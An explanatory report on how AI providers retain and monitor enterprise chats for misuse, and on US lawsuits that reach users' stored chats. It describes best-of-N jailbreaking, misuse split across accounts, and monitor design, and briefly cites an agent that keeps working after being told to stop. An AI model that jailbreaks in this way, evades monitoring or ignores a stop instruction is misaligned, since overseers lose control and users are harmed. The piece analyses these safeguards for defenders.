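Until June 2026, a business that qualified for ZDR could generally use it with a provider's best models. On June 9, Anthropic designated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as Covered Models, meaning it considers their capabilities risky enough if misused to need extra safeguards. It began keeping prompts sent to them and their answers for 30 days on every platform. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to approved partners.

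The rule affected only customers with ZDR, who had to turn retention on or stay with older models. Anthropic already stored text from consumers and ordinary business customers. It promised that its staff could not read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open it through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

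OpenAI answered on August 19 with a preview of Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for misuse across a customer's related requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and may choose to show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal. Axios reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

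On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design, developed with more than 100 companies, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of that data for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it hard to use models that required retention. It offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until the system was ready.

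| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or encrypted with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | Customers could opt to, if eligible | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who reads flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review |

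Neither system is a routine part of the product yet. OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By November, its documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage, and referred them to the white paper for details. But the company's API changelog listed no launch through November 5. This suggests that approved customers can arrange the system with OpenAI and that nobody can simply switch it on.

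Anthropic had aimed for broad availability in the fall. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* sign-up page describes a phased rollout to eligible customers and says that filling in the form does not guarantee access. Meanwhile, Anthropic has put more models under the retention rule, adding Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on August 31 and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Covered Models*.

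### Does detecting misuse require a stored copy?

The case for Anthropic's June rule has three steps:

1. Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.
2. Detecting it requires stored content from earlier requests.
3. So the provider has to store its customers' content.

Both companies accept step 1, and the evidence for it is good. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of success, then 500 of them succeed at least once with probability

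1 − (199 ÷ 200)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

A check that sees one request at a time would notice little, because each variation looks like a single odd question. The Next Web reports a case from an OpenAI interview in which several conversations each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is preparing a cyberattack. Such a check could also miss a thief using a stolen password, whose first request may look just like an employee's. OpenAI also describes a danger from the model itself, such as an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop.

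Before Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's ZDR-compatible checks judged each request separately. In cybersecurity, OpenAI partly makes up for this by running additional checks on ZDR customers' individual requests and blocking more of them. A suspicious request can fail halfway through an answer. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may also limit access for one user or the whole organization. A hospital security team with ZDR may therefore find that its legitimate requests fail more often than they would without ZDR.

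*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who argues that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information over time. That information need not be the text of the prompts. To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, a provider could store a short numerical fingerprint of each prompt, designed so that similar prompts have similar fingerprints, and count how many near-matches an account sends in an hour. It could then discard the prompts.

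Fingerprints would do much less against a spy who breaks an operation into unrelated-looking tasks and spreads them over three weeks and ten accounts. They also can't help with methods that nobody has thought of yet. A provider that learns in July how a new kind of attack works can search June's conversations for it only if somebody kept them. Anthropic argued in September that checking each interaction and instantly discarding it is not enough. That is a strong argument against keeping nothing, and providers probably do need full text to catch slow, disguised misuse, but it does not show that they need it for every kind.

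Both companies' new designs accept that somebody must keep the text, but not that the provider must hold a copy it can read. With Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can hold the copy. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the company's systems as analyzing the content, discarding it and keeping only narrow signals about any abuse. In the version with OpenAI-run storage, OpenAI holds a copy but can't decrypt it without the customer's keys.

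Step 3 was already weak under the June rule, because when customers used Fable 5 through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained text stayed with that provider. If monitoring could work there, Anthropic did not need to hold the text itself. Its change of position in September fits this reading better than the idea that customers persuaded the company to accept less safety.

Keeping its own copy of the logs also creates work and risk for the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue. Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI's design, which he said shifts the burden of investigating misuse rather than removing it. A large bank has a team for this, while a 60-bed hospital may have one person who also handles other IT work. The hospital would also own a log of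 every prompt, including the administrator's report. That log would not have existed under the old form of ZDR, and thieves or lawyers who could not have obtained it from the provider might obtain it from the hospital.

### Software that can scan the text can read it

The most serious objection to both designs is that a program can't search an incident report for signs of misuse without reading it. Encryption protects only the stored copy. OpenAI promises only that its personnel can't see the text, which its software can still read. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose customers still have to store data that its systems can monitor.

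Misuse monitoring raises concerns that answering a prompt doesn't. Answering takes seconds, while the monitoring software can scan the same report repeatedly throughout its window. A customer who asks for a summary also knows what to expect, but can't see what a misuse detector produces. Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that the provider's computers must process every prompt anyway, and that a hospital that doesn't trust OpenAI's software with its text shouldn't send it, but this doesn't address the repeated scanning or the hidden results.

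An alert that contains only a misuse category and a severity level reveals very little. If OpenAI used 30 categories and four levels, each alert would be one of 120 possible messages, or about 7 bits of information. The patient's nine-digit number alone needs 30 bits, so sending the whole report this way would take a great many alerts. The protection depends on the software sending nothing else, and the customer has to take that on trust unless someone outside the company can inspect the software.

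Where the software runs also matters, but Anthropic does not specify this in its announcement. It does warn customers that their cloud provider will charge them for reads and for data egress, the transfer of data out of the cloud. This suggests that at least some of the text leaves the customer's account for detection. A Wells Fargo executive quoted in the announcement says the bank keeps custody of the logs while Anthropic runs the detection.

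Confidential computing could let customers check part of a zero data retention commitment. The program runs in a section of a processor that the machine's operator can't look into. Before the program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The customer's system compares the fingerprint with that of a program its experts have inspected, and releases the decryption keys only if the two fingerprints match. *Confidential Inference Paper*, published jointly by Anthropic and the research company Pattern Labs, lists hardware isolation and attestation among the guarantees that a service provider would need.

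OpenAI did not mention attestation in its August preview, but it is working on the approach. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, gave a talk about it at a conference of USENIX, an association of computer systems researchers. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that such hardware can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that customers could audit them. It also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Each new version of the detector has a new fingerprint, so somebody would have to inspect it before customers release their keys to it. Appeals are difficult because the provider can't look at the text to see whether its software made a mistake.

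Publishing a misuse detector's code for inspection would show attackers how to avoid it, so a provider might show the code only to a few auditors, whom customers would have to trust. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists what else users of confidential computing still have to trust, including the hardware maker, network operators and the abuse monitoring system.

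For now, the outside evidence is mostly conventional auditing. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy controls from July 1, 2025, to June 30, 2026. Only customers with an account can read it. The audit period ended seven weeks before OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, so the report doesn't show whether the new system works as described. A hospital would need next year's report and would have to check that the auditors examined this system. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verification.

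### How a provider can withdraw ZDR

Two clauses in OpenAI's documentation allow the company to make a model ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for a particular customer. In both cases, OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, but the documentation sets no minimum notice period.

Under its Private Retention clause, OpenAI stores customer content in encrypted monitoring logs on its own infrastructure. It may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated checks, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. The published clause sets no conditions on when OpenAI can apply it.

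OpenAI may use Safety Retention only when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It affects fewer requests than Private Retention, because OpenAI keeps only content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, but OpenAI's staff may read that content. Safety Retention is therefore worse for an innocent customer whose work sounds alarming, such as a hospital that treats poisonings. Private Retention would store more of the hospital's text, but people would normally not see it.

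Anthropic withdraws ZDR by model. Once it designates a model as covered, the 30-day rule applies on every platform that offers the model, and ZDR is unavailable in any workspace with access to it. If one developer at the vendor wants to try Fable 5.2, the vendor needs a separate workspace for the experiment to keep ZDR in the workspace that handles incident reports. Older Claude models keep their existing terms. By November, Anthropic had designated three successive generations in five months, so a customer that insisted on ordinary ZDR was using models that fell further behind with each release.

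Anthropic's temporary ZDR for the Fable models fills this gap for some customers. Under Anthropic's revised policy, organizations that qualify receive a notice. The offer covers a customer's own internal business applications. Software companies that sell products built on Claude may extend it to their eligible customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic, so the administrator's hospital can't assume that its vendor's arrangement covers her reports. Anthropic calls the offer a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

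Companies have reasonable grounds for such clauses, because they can't know in advance what their next model will make possible. A company that promised ZDR on every future model might have to either break a contract or release a model it can't monitor. But the clauses leave most of the uncertainty with the customer. A hospital that builds its discharge system around Fable 5.2 under the temporary terms might have to choose at short notice between letting Anthropic store patients' details and rebuilding the system around an older model.

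Withdrawing zero data retention (ZDR) affects only later requests. If OpenAI discards the administrator's report in October and withdraws ZDR from the vendor in December, it can't recover the report's text. Any files that the vendor uploaded in October and never deleted will have been in OpenAI's storage the whole time.

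## Lawsuits that reach everyone's chats

A court can also reach whatever a provider has stored. In the United States, a company facing a lawsuit has to stop destroying records that may be evidence, and a judge who doubts it will comply can issue a preservation order. During discovery, each side can make the other hand over records relevant to a claim or defense. The request must also be proportional, meaning the records matter enough to the case to justify the cost and intrusion.

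If OpenAI has the administrator's chat about the medication error in storage, someone suing OpenAI can ask for it, just as they might ask for the company's own emails. She and the patient aren't parties to the lawsuit, so they would have no real chance to object. When a few ChatGPT users tried to join the copyright case against OpenAI, the court turned them away because they weren't parties to it, according to *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* (2025).

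The New York Times brought that case against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. Other news organizations have since joined it, and the court handles it together with lawsuits by authors. As ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) explains, the newspapers accuse the companies of building their AI with millions of news articles. They also claim that ChatGPT's answers copy those articles. The second claim makes users' chats evidence because they contain the alleged copies.

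### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the newspapers complained that OpenAI was erasing chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, at first refused to make the company preserve everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would. On May 13 she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

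OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. That holds only if deleted chats resemble the others. In her May 16 order, Wang repeated her January example of a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, accepted this reasoning in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

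The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many users do this, and people have many other reasons to delete a chat about a medication error or an illness. In its June 3 objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI complained that no evidence justified so broad an order. Wang had invited both sides to suggest a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest. Keeping a large random sample of the deleted chats might have answered the question and let OpenAI erase the others.

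The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) by Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer. It also covered temporary chats, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out. It did not cover Enterprise, Edu or ZDR customers. At a hearing on May 27, Wang clarified that the order excluded Enterprise and reassured OpenAI that it was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

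The preservation order lasted four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats after September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to about 90 web domains, mostly small news sites, that the newspapers had listed, wherever the users were.

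In an October 22, 2025 update, OpenAI said that a small, audited legal and security team could open the April to September data, and that it would not give the data to the Times or the court "at this time". So if the administrator works in Ohio and deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI may have kept it long after the usual 30 days, though the agreement exempted a chat that a colleague in Dublin deleted the same day.

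### Twenty million saved chats

The preservation order only stopped OpenAI from erasing chats. The newspapers also wanted to read some chats, and that dispute was about ones users had never deleted.

In May 2024, the newspapers asked OpenAI for chat logs related to their articles. OpenAI couldn't search for them by content because it compresses older conversations for long-term storage, which leaves only a little metadata, such as the creation date, searchable. The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample for OpenAI to decompress. The newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

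The numbers are so large because the chats the newspapers want are rare. Their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be specifically relevant. OpenAI had itself relied on Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

sample size = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the share of chats being counted, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If p is 0.001%, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 relevant chats, and the margin of error is about 14% of p. A sample of 100,000 would probably contain one relevant chat or none. The larger sample would also include about 19,999,800 chats that aren't relevant.

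In August 2025 the newspapers picked the conversations for their sample from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began removing identifying details from them. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. The records contain what users typed as well as ChatGPT's answers, although the court calls them "output logs".

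In October the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the chats that a search found. On November 7, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. She refused to reconsider on December 3, and the next day she ordered OpenAI to give the authors the same chats. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026.

| Kind of chat | Did the May 2025 order preserve it? | Is it in the 20 million sample? |
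|---|---|---|
| Saved in a personal account | OpenAI already kept it | Possibly, if it dates from December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Deleted | Yes | No |
| Temporary | Yes | No |
| From an account with the training opt-out | Yes, if deleted or temporary | Possibly, if saved |
| Enterprise | No | No |
| API without ZDR | Yes | No, only consumer chats |
| API with ZDR | No | No |

Wang's orders made no exception for the training opt-out. OpenAI stores saved chats from opted-out accounts like any others, so the newspapers could presumably choose from those too. Someone who turned off training in 2023 and kept their chat history would have had less protection from this lawsuit than someone who left training on and deleted all their chats.

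### The case in 2026

The day after Stein's ruling, Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the newspapers wanted OpenAI to retrieve and share possibly millions of deleted chats as well. They also alleged that OpenAI had replaced over a million of the logs they had requested, according to *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence* in the New York Daily News, which is one of the plaintiffs.

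On March 9, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, which makes them more likely to contain copies of those works. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". The two sides were to work out privacy protections in a confidential conference that Friday. It is unclear whether the logs include deleted or temporary chats.

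With the first sample, they total 108 million, close to the 120 million that the newspapers had stopped requesting in 2025.

In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of misrepresenting its ability to search its data, and of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its August 14 reply, it argued that the newspapers had based their request on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). In early November both sides were still waiting for Stein to decide whether he could settle the copyright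 claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Was it necessary to hand over every chat?

OpenAI had proposed a narrower method. Both sides would agree on search terms and use n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a chat shares with an article. OpenAI would hand over the matches and describe the remaining chats with classifiers, which sort conversations by type without showing their contents. The newspapers estimated that the lawyers would have received between 200 and 1,200 chats.

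Wang found that the other chats were also relevant because of OpenAI's defense. The company argues that copying the articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to newspapers. The newspapers are entitled to check that claim, and the evidence for or against it is in the ordinary chats.

OpenAI replied that classifiers could measure ordinary use well enough. They could count chats about cooking or homework, but the newspapers would have to trust OpenAI's software to recognize news. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that a party that controls the search tool also controls what the other side can verify. N-gram matching would also miss answers that paraphrase an article or attribute an invented claim to the Times. These are good reasons to let the newspapers' experts test the search on a smaller set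 of full chats, but weaker reasons to hand over all 20 million, especially since Wang had told the parties in May 2025 to use classifiers and non-content information for API logs to avoid privacy concerns.

In a November 12 letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company also said it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale". It added that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is only partly fair, because Google doesn't write its users' emails, while the newspapers are suing over text that ChatGPT wrote. It fits what users typed or pasted into their chats much better, including anything like the incident report.

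Both judges pointed out that 20 million chats are few beside the tens of billions that OpenAI stores. This lowers each user's chance of inclusion, but does nothing for the people who are included. If OpenAI had 40 billion chats and the newspapers had picked at random, each chat would have a 1 in 2,000 chance. For someone with 1,000 saved chats, the chance that at least one is in the sample would be

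1 − (1,999 ÷ 2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

OpenAI relied mainly on *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court faulted a judge for ordering disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without limiting it to the relevant ones. Stein distinguished the case because investigators had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT users gave OpenAI their text voluntarily. That is true of the administrator but not of the patient, who never gave OpenAI anything.

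Stein could approve the order without deciding whether he would have chosen the same method himself, because a district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. He found that it was neither, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports, and that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

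OpenAI had also asked for the Times' own chats with ChatExplorer, a tool that runs on OpenAI's models. In *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025), Wang declined to make the newspaper produce them. OpenAI called this inconsistent, since the Times had won protection for the same kinds of private information that users' chats contain. As a party to the case, the Times had lawyers who could claim a reporter's privilege for its logs. Some users' chats may be privileged too, but those users had no lawyer in the case to claim it.

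### Does removing names protect the patient?

The judges relied heavily on de-identification and on the protective order, a court order that limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. Suppose the administrator had pasted in her report in March 2024 and it ended up in the sample. OpenAI's software is supposed to find and remove the patient's name and record number. Without those, nobody should be able to connect the report to the patient, so reading it should do the patient no harm.

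The first of these claims is mostly sound, because a program that removes direct identifiers will find most of them, though probably not all. Anderson Kill says it is unclear how thorough OpenAI's process is.

The second claim is much weaker. OpenAI told the court in its memorandum of December 10, 2025 that its process is not designed to remove private details that don't directly identify someone, including medical ones. So the report might still describe a 34-year-old woman with appendicitis who received ten times the prescribed dose of morphine at a hospital in a city of 500,000 people. About 3,300 of the city's residents would be women of that age. If one person in 1,000 gets appendicitis each year, about three of these women would get it each year, or one every three or four months. Her age, sex, city, illness and month of admission are probably enough to single her out, even without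 the overdose.

Someone would still need to know who the woman was. Her colleagues, neighbors or ward staff might recognize her at once, but a copyright lawyer in Manhattan almost certainly wouldn't. Strangers can sometimes identify people from such records, though. In the best-known example, which OpenAI's memorandum cites, AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names in August 2006, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

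The AOL case shows that removing names can fail to protect people's identities, but the risk here is lower. AOL published its data for anyone to see, while only a limited group of lawyers and experts will see the ChatGPT sample. AOL also released many searches by each person, which reporters could combine. Most people in the ChatGPT sample will have only one or a few chats in it, although a single long conversation that a user returns to for months can reveal just as much. Language models also make it easier to identify people than it was in 2006, because they can infer personal facts from scattered details.

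The third claim, that an unidentified chat can do no harm, depends on what the chat contains. It is roughly right for the patient, who mainly needs people not to know the report is about her. But a competitor could use a programmer's confidential source code or a trader's strategy without knowing who wrote it.

The protective order addresses some of this by limiting what the lawyers and experts can do with the chats. But in *Rajaratnam*, the appeals court held that such an order was not enough to protect people's privacy, because it did not prevent the first disclosure to the other side. For most users the combination is decent protection against public exposure, but it is much less reassuring for a hospital with a duty not to disclose the report at all.

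Stronger redaction would also damage the evidence. The newspapers complain in their July 2026 motion that OpenAI redacted the logs until they were "unusable", while OpenAI says that de-identification leaves private information behind. Both could be right, because software that masks every name may hide the journalists and newspapers the case is about and still leave in the patient's story.

### Similar demands in other cases

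In a California lawsuit brought by the music publisher Concord and others, the judge ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million records of prompts and answers. Wang treated the order as a precedent. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered the whole sample voluntarily, so the court never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand that the company opposed. If OpenAI is right, Anthropic's users were worse off than OpenAI's, because neither side argued for their privacy.

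In a 2021 case against the weight-loss company Noom, a judge in the same New York district refused to give the plaintiffs customers' complete chats. She ordered the chats to be searched by keyword instead, to keep out irrelevant remarks, such as those about food anxieties. Wang found that case different because every chat in OpenAI's sample bears on its fair use defense. Other AI companies that base their defense on how people generally use their chatbots may therefore expose their users' unrelated chats to discovery.

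Courts in countries such as Germany and France generally don't order such broad disclosure before a trial, so this kind of demand is less likely to start there. But American orders can affect users elsewhere. From May 2025, OpenAI had to preserve Europeans' deleted chats, regardless of European privacy law on erasure. After months of litigation, the October agreement exempted those chats, but not those of users in Canada or Japan.

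### What a court cannot recover

Wang could stop OpenAI from deleting chats, but she could not bring back text that it had never stored or had already erased. Her order did not cover ZDR customers because OpenAI had no copies of their requests to preserve. She also left out Enterprise customers, but OpenAI does store their chats, so a judge in another case could include them.

ZDR protects a customer in this way only if nobody else stored the text. The reporting tool's vendor may keep its own logs, which a court can order it to preserve. Providers may also lose track of what they hold, judging by the 88 million "recently discovered" logs.

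Future preservation orders may be narrower. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A provider with such a system could ask a judge to exempt most of its users, but it would find it harder to argue that it is technically unable to comply.

For an ordinary user, whether OpenAI kept a deleted chat depended on when the user deleted it. If the administrator deleted a chat on February 1, 2025, OpenAI should have erased it by March 3, ten weeks before the order. If she deleted one on April 25, the 30 days would have ended on May 25, after the order, and OpenAI may have had to keep it. If she deleted one on October 10, OpenAI would have erased it on the normal schedule.

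## A user's own chats as evidence

If the patient sues the hospital over the medication error, her lawyers will want the administrator's chat, not a sample of 20 million chats. They can demand that chat from the administrator and the hospital, or from OpenAI.

Discovery in a US federal lawsuit covers documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control". A chat on OpenAI's servers usually counts, because the account holder can open and download it. If a hospital is a party, it controls any workspace that it manages. It may not control an administrator's personal account, but the lawyers seeking her chats can send her a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a criminal case, agents can search a suspect's home and devices once a judge has found probable cause and issued a warrant.

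OpenAI's settings can't protect a user from a demand for her chats while she still has a copy. Opting out of training leaves the chat in her account. A temporary chat doesn't appear in her history, but any summary she pasted into an email to the board still exists. Even if every copy is gone, a lawyer can question her under oath about what she typed.

### Heppner's conversations with Claude

Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, an executive of GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors out of more than $150 million. He has pleaded not guilty. In 2025, after learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defense. His lawyers had not suggested it. When the FBI arrested him that November, agents searched his home and seized documents and devices that included about 31 records of these conversations. Because the agents found the records in his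 home, it did not matter whether Anthropic had kept or deleted its own copies.

His lawyers claimed that the records were privileged. The question was apparently new in US courts. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, a federal judge's opinion from Manhattan, tested the claim against the three elements of attorney-client privilege. The privilege covers a communication

- between a client and a lawyer
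- that they intend to keep confidential and do keep confidential
- for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice.

Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff considered enough to rule out privilege. He also found that the chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties. He thought the purpose of the chats was harder to decide, since Heppner said he had written them to talk to his lawyers. But Heppner had acted on his own, so Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude about legal advice, it said it wasn't a lawyer and couldn't give formal legal advice. Giving the records to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

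Rakoff left open the possibility that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it could have counted as their agent, much as an accountant hired by a lawyer can.

The administrator's chat about the incident report would easily fail this test, since she wasn't talking to a lawyer or asking for legal advice. The hospital could have more trouble with a footnote in the opinion, where Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If the hospital's lawyer emailed the administrator advice about the overdose and she pasted it into a chatbot to get a plainer version, the patient's lawyers could cite Heppner to argue that the advice is no longer privileged. The hospital could reply that the privilege belongs to it and that she had no authority to give it up.

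### Material prepared for a lawsuit

A second protection, the work product doctrine, doesn't require a conversation with a lawyer. In federal civil cases, it covers documents and other tangible things prepared by or for a party or its representative in anticipation of litigation or for trial. An opponent can sometimes get this material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Judges almost never order a lawyer to disclose opinions and legal theories, known as opinion work product.

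A week before Rakoff published his opinion, Patti (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan, applied the work product doctrine to a woman who was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer. Gilbarco had already questioned her at length under oath about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, and it wanted everything related to that use. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti refused because the request came too late, the material was barely relevant if at all, and in any case it was her work product. Gilbarco argued that she had waived the protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Patti answered that chatbots "are tools, not persons", and that a person waives the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

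Rakoff rejected Heppner's work product claim because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the reports and the reports didn't reflect their strategy. In his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), a commentary by the law firm McGuireWoods, calls this part of the ruling surprising. The text of the rule for civil cases conflicts with Rakoff's view, since it protects material prepared "by or for" a party. In an order in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Colorado magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) points out that rulemakers amended the rule in 1970 to extend protection beyond lawyers. Heppner's case was criminal, and he had lawyers, whereas Morgan and Warner represented themselves. The law firm Jones Walker considers the Heppner and Warner rulings both correct on their facts.

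The doctrine would not help the administrator much, because a summary for the board is ordinary business. In his order, Patti let Gilbarco withhold two reports on internal investigations because the company had prepared them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. If the hospital's lawyer had asked the administrator for the summary after the family threatened to sue, the doctrine would be much more likely to protect it.

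Prompts written by lawyers have the strongest claim to protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors accused the company of training ChatGPT on their books. Their lawyers had tested ChatGPT before suing, and OpenAI asked for all the prompts and answers, including tests that didn't support the authors' case. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce them, but the district judge overruled the order in August 2024 because the prompts reflected the lawyers' opinions about how to question ChatGPT (eDiscovery Today, *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*, 2024). The authors had given up protection only for the prompts used in their complaint (McGuireWoods, 2024).

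*Tremblay* doesn't fully fit Patti's rule about adversaries. The lawyers kept work-product protection for their prompts even though they had typed them into a product run by the company they were about to sue, and OpenAI presumably had copies on its servers.

Expert witnesses get much less protection. In May 2026 a federal court in Connecticut ordered an environmental group suing Shell to disclose any prompts its expert had used to choose documents, or to certify after a careful search that there were none. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported that a district judge had held that such prompts are part of the basis for an expert's opinions, in a case where nobody had kept a complete record of them.

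### How much the provider's terms mattered

Judges issued at least eight opinions on AI chats in about four months of 2026, according to *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, an overview by the law firm Baker Donelson. All came from trial courts, and no appeals court had reviewed them, so none binds other courts. The table compares six rulings from 2026.

| Ruling | Whose chats | Protected? | Effect of the provider's terms |
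|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, February 10 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes | None |
| Heppner, February 17 | A defendant with lawyers, acting alone | No | The privacy policy defeated confidentiality |
| Morgan, March 30 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but not the name of the tool | Training did not waive protection |
| Tate Group, June 3 | A company executive | Mostly | None, since the chatbot was not an adversary |
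| Assini, June 4 | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes | None; the judge followed Morgan |
| Fontainebleau, October 21 | A defendant in a civil case | Only with evidence for each document | None by itself |

In Tate Group, a Texas business court privately read the executive's ChatGPT conversations before ruling, and made the company hand over the pages that weren't work product. The Florida judge in Fontainebleau demanded more proof than the earlier civil rulings had. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the judge held that using AI neither establishes nor removes protection, so a party has to show why it created each document.

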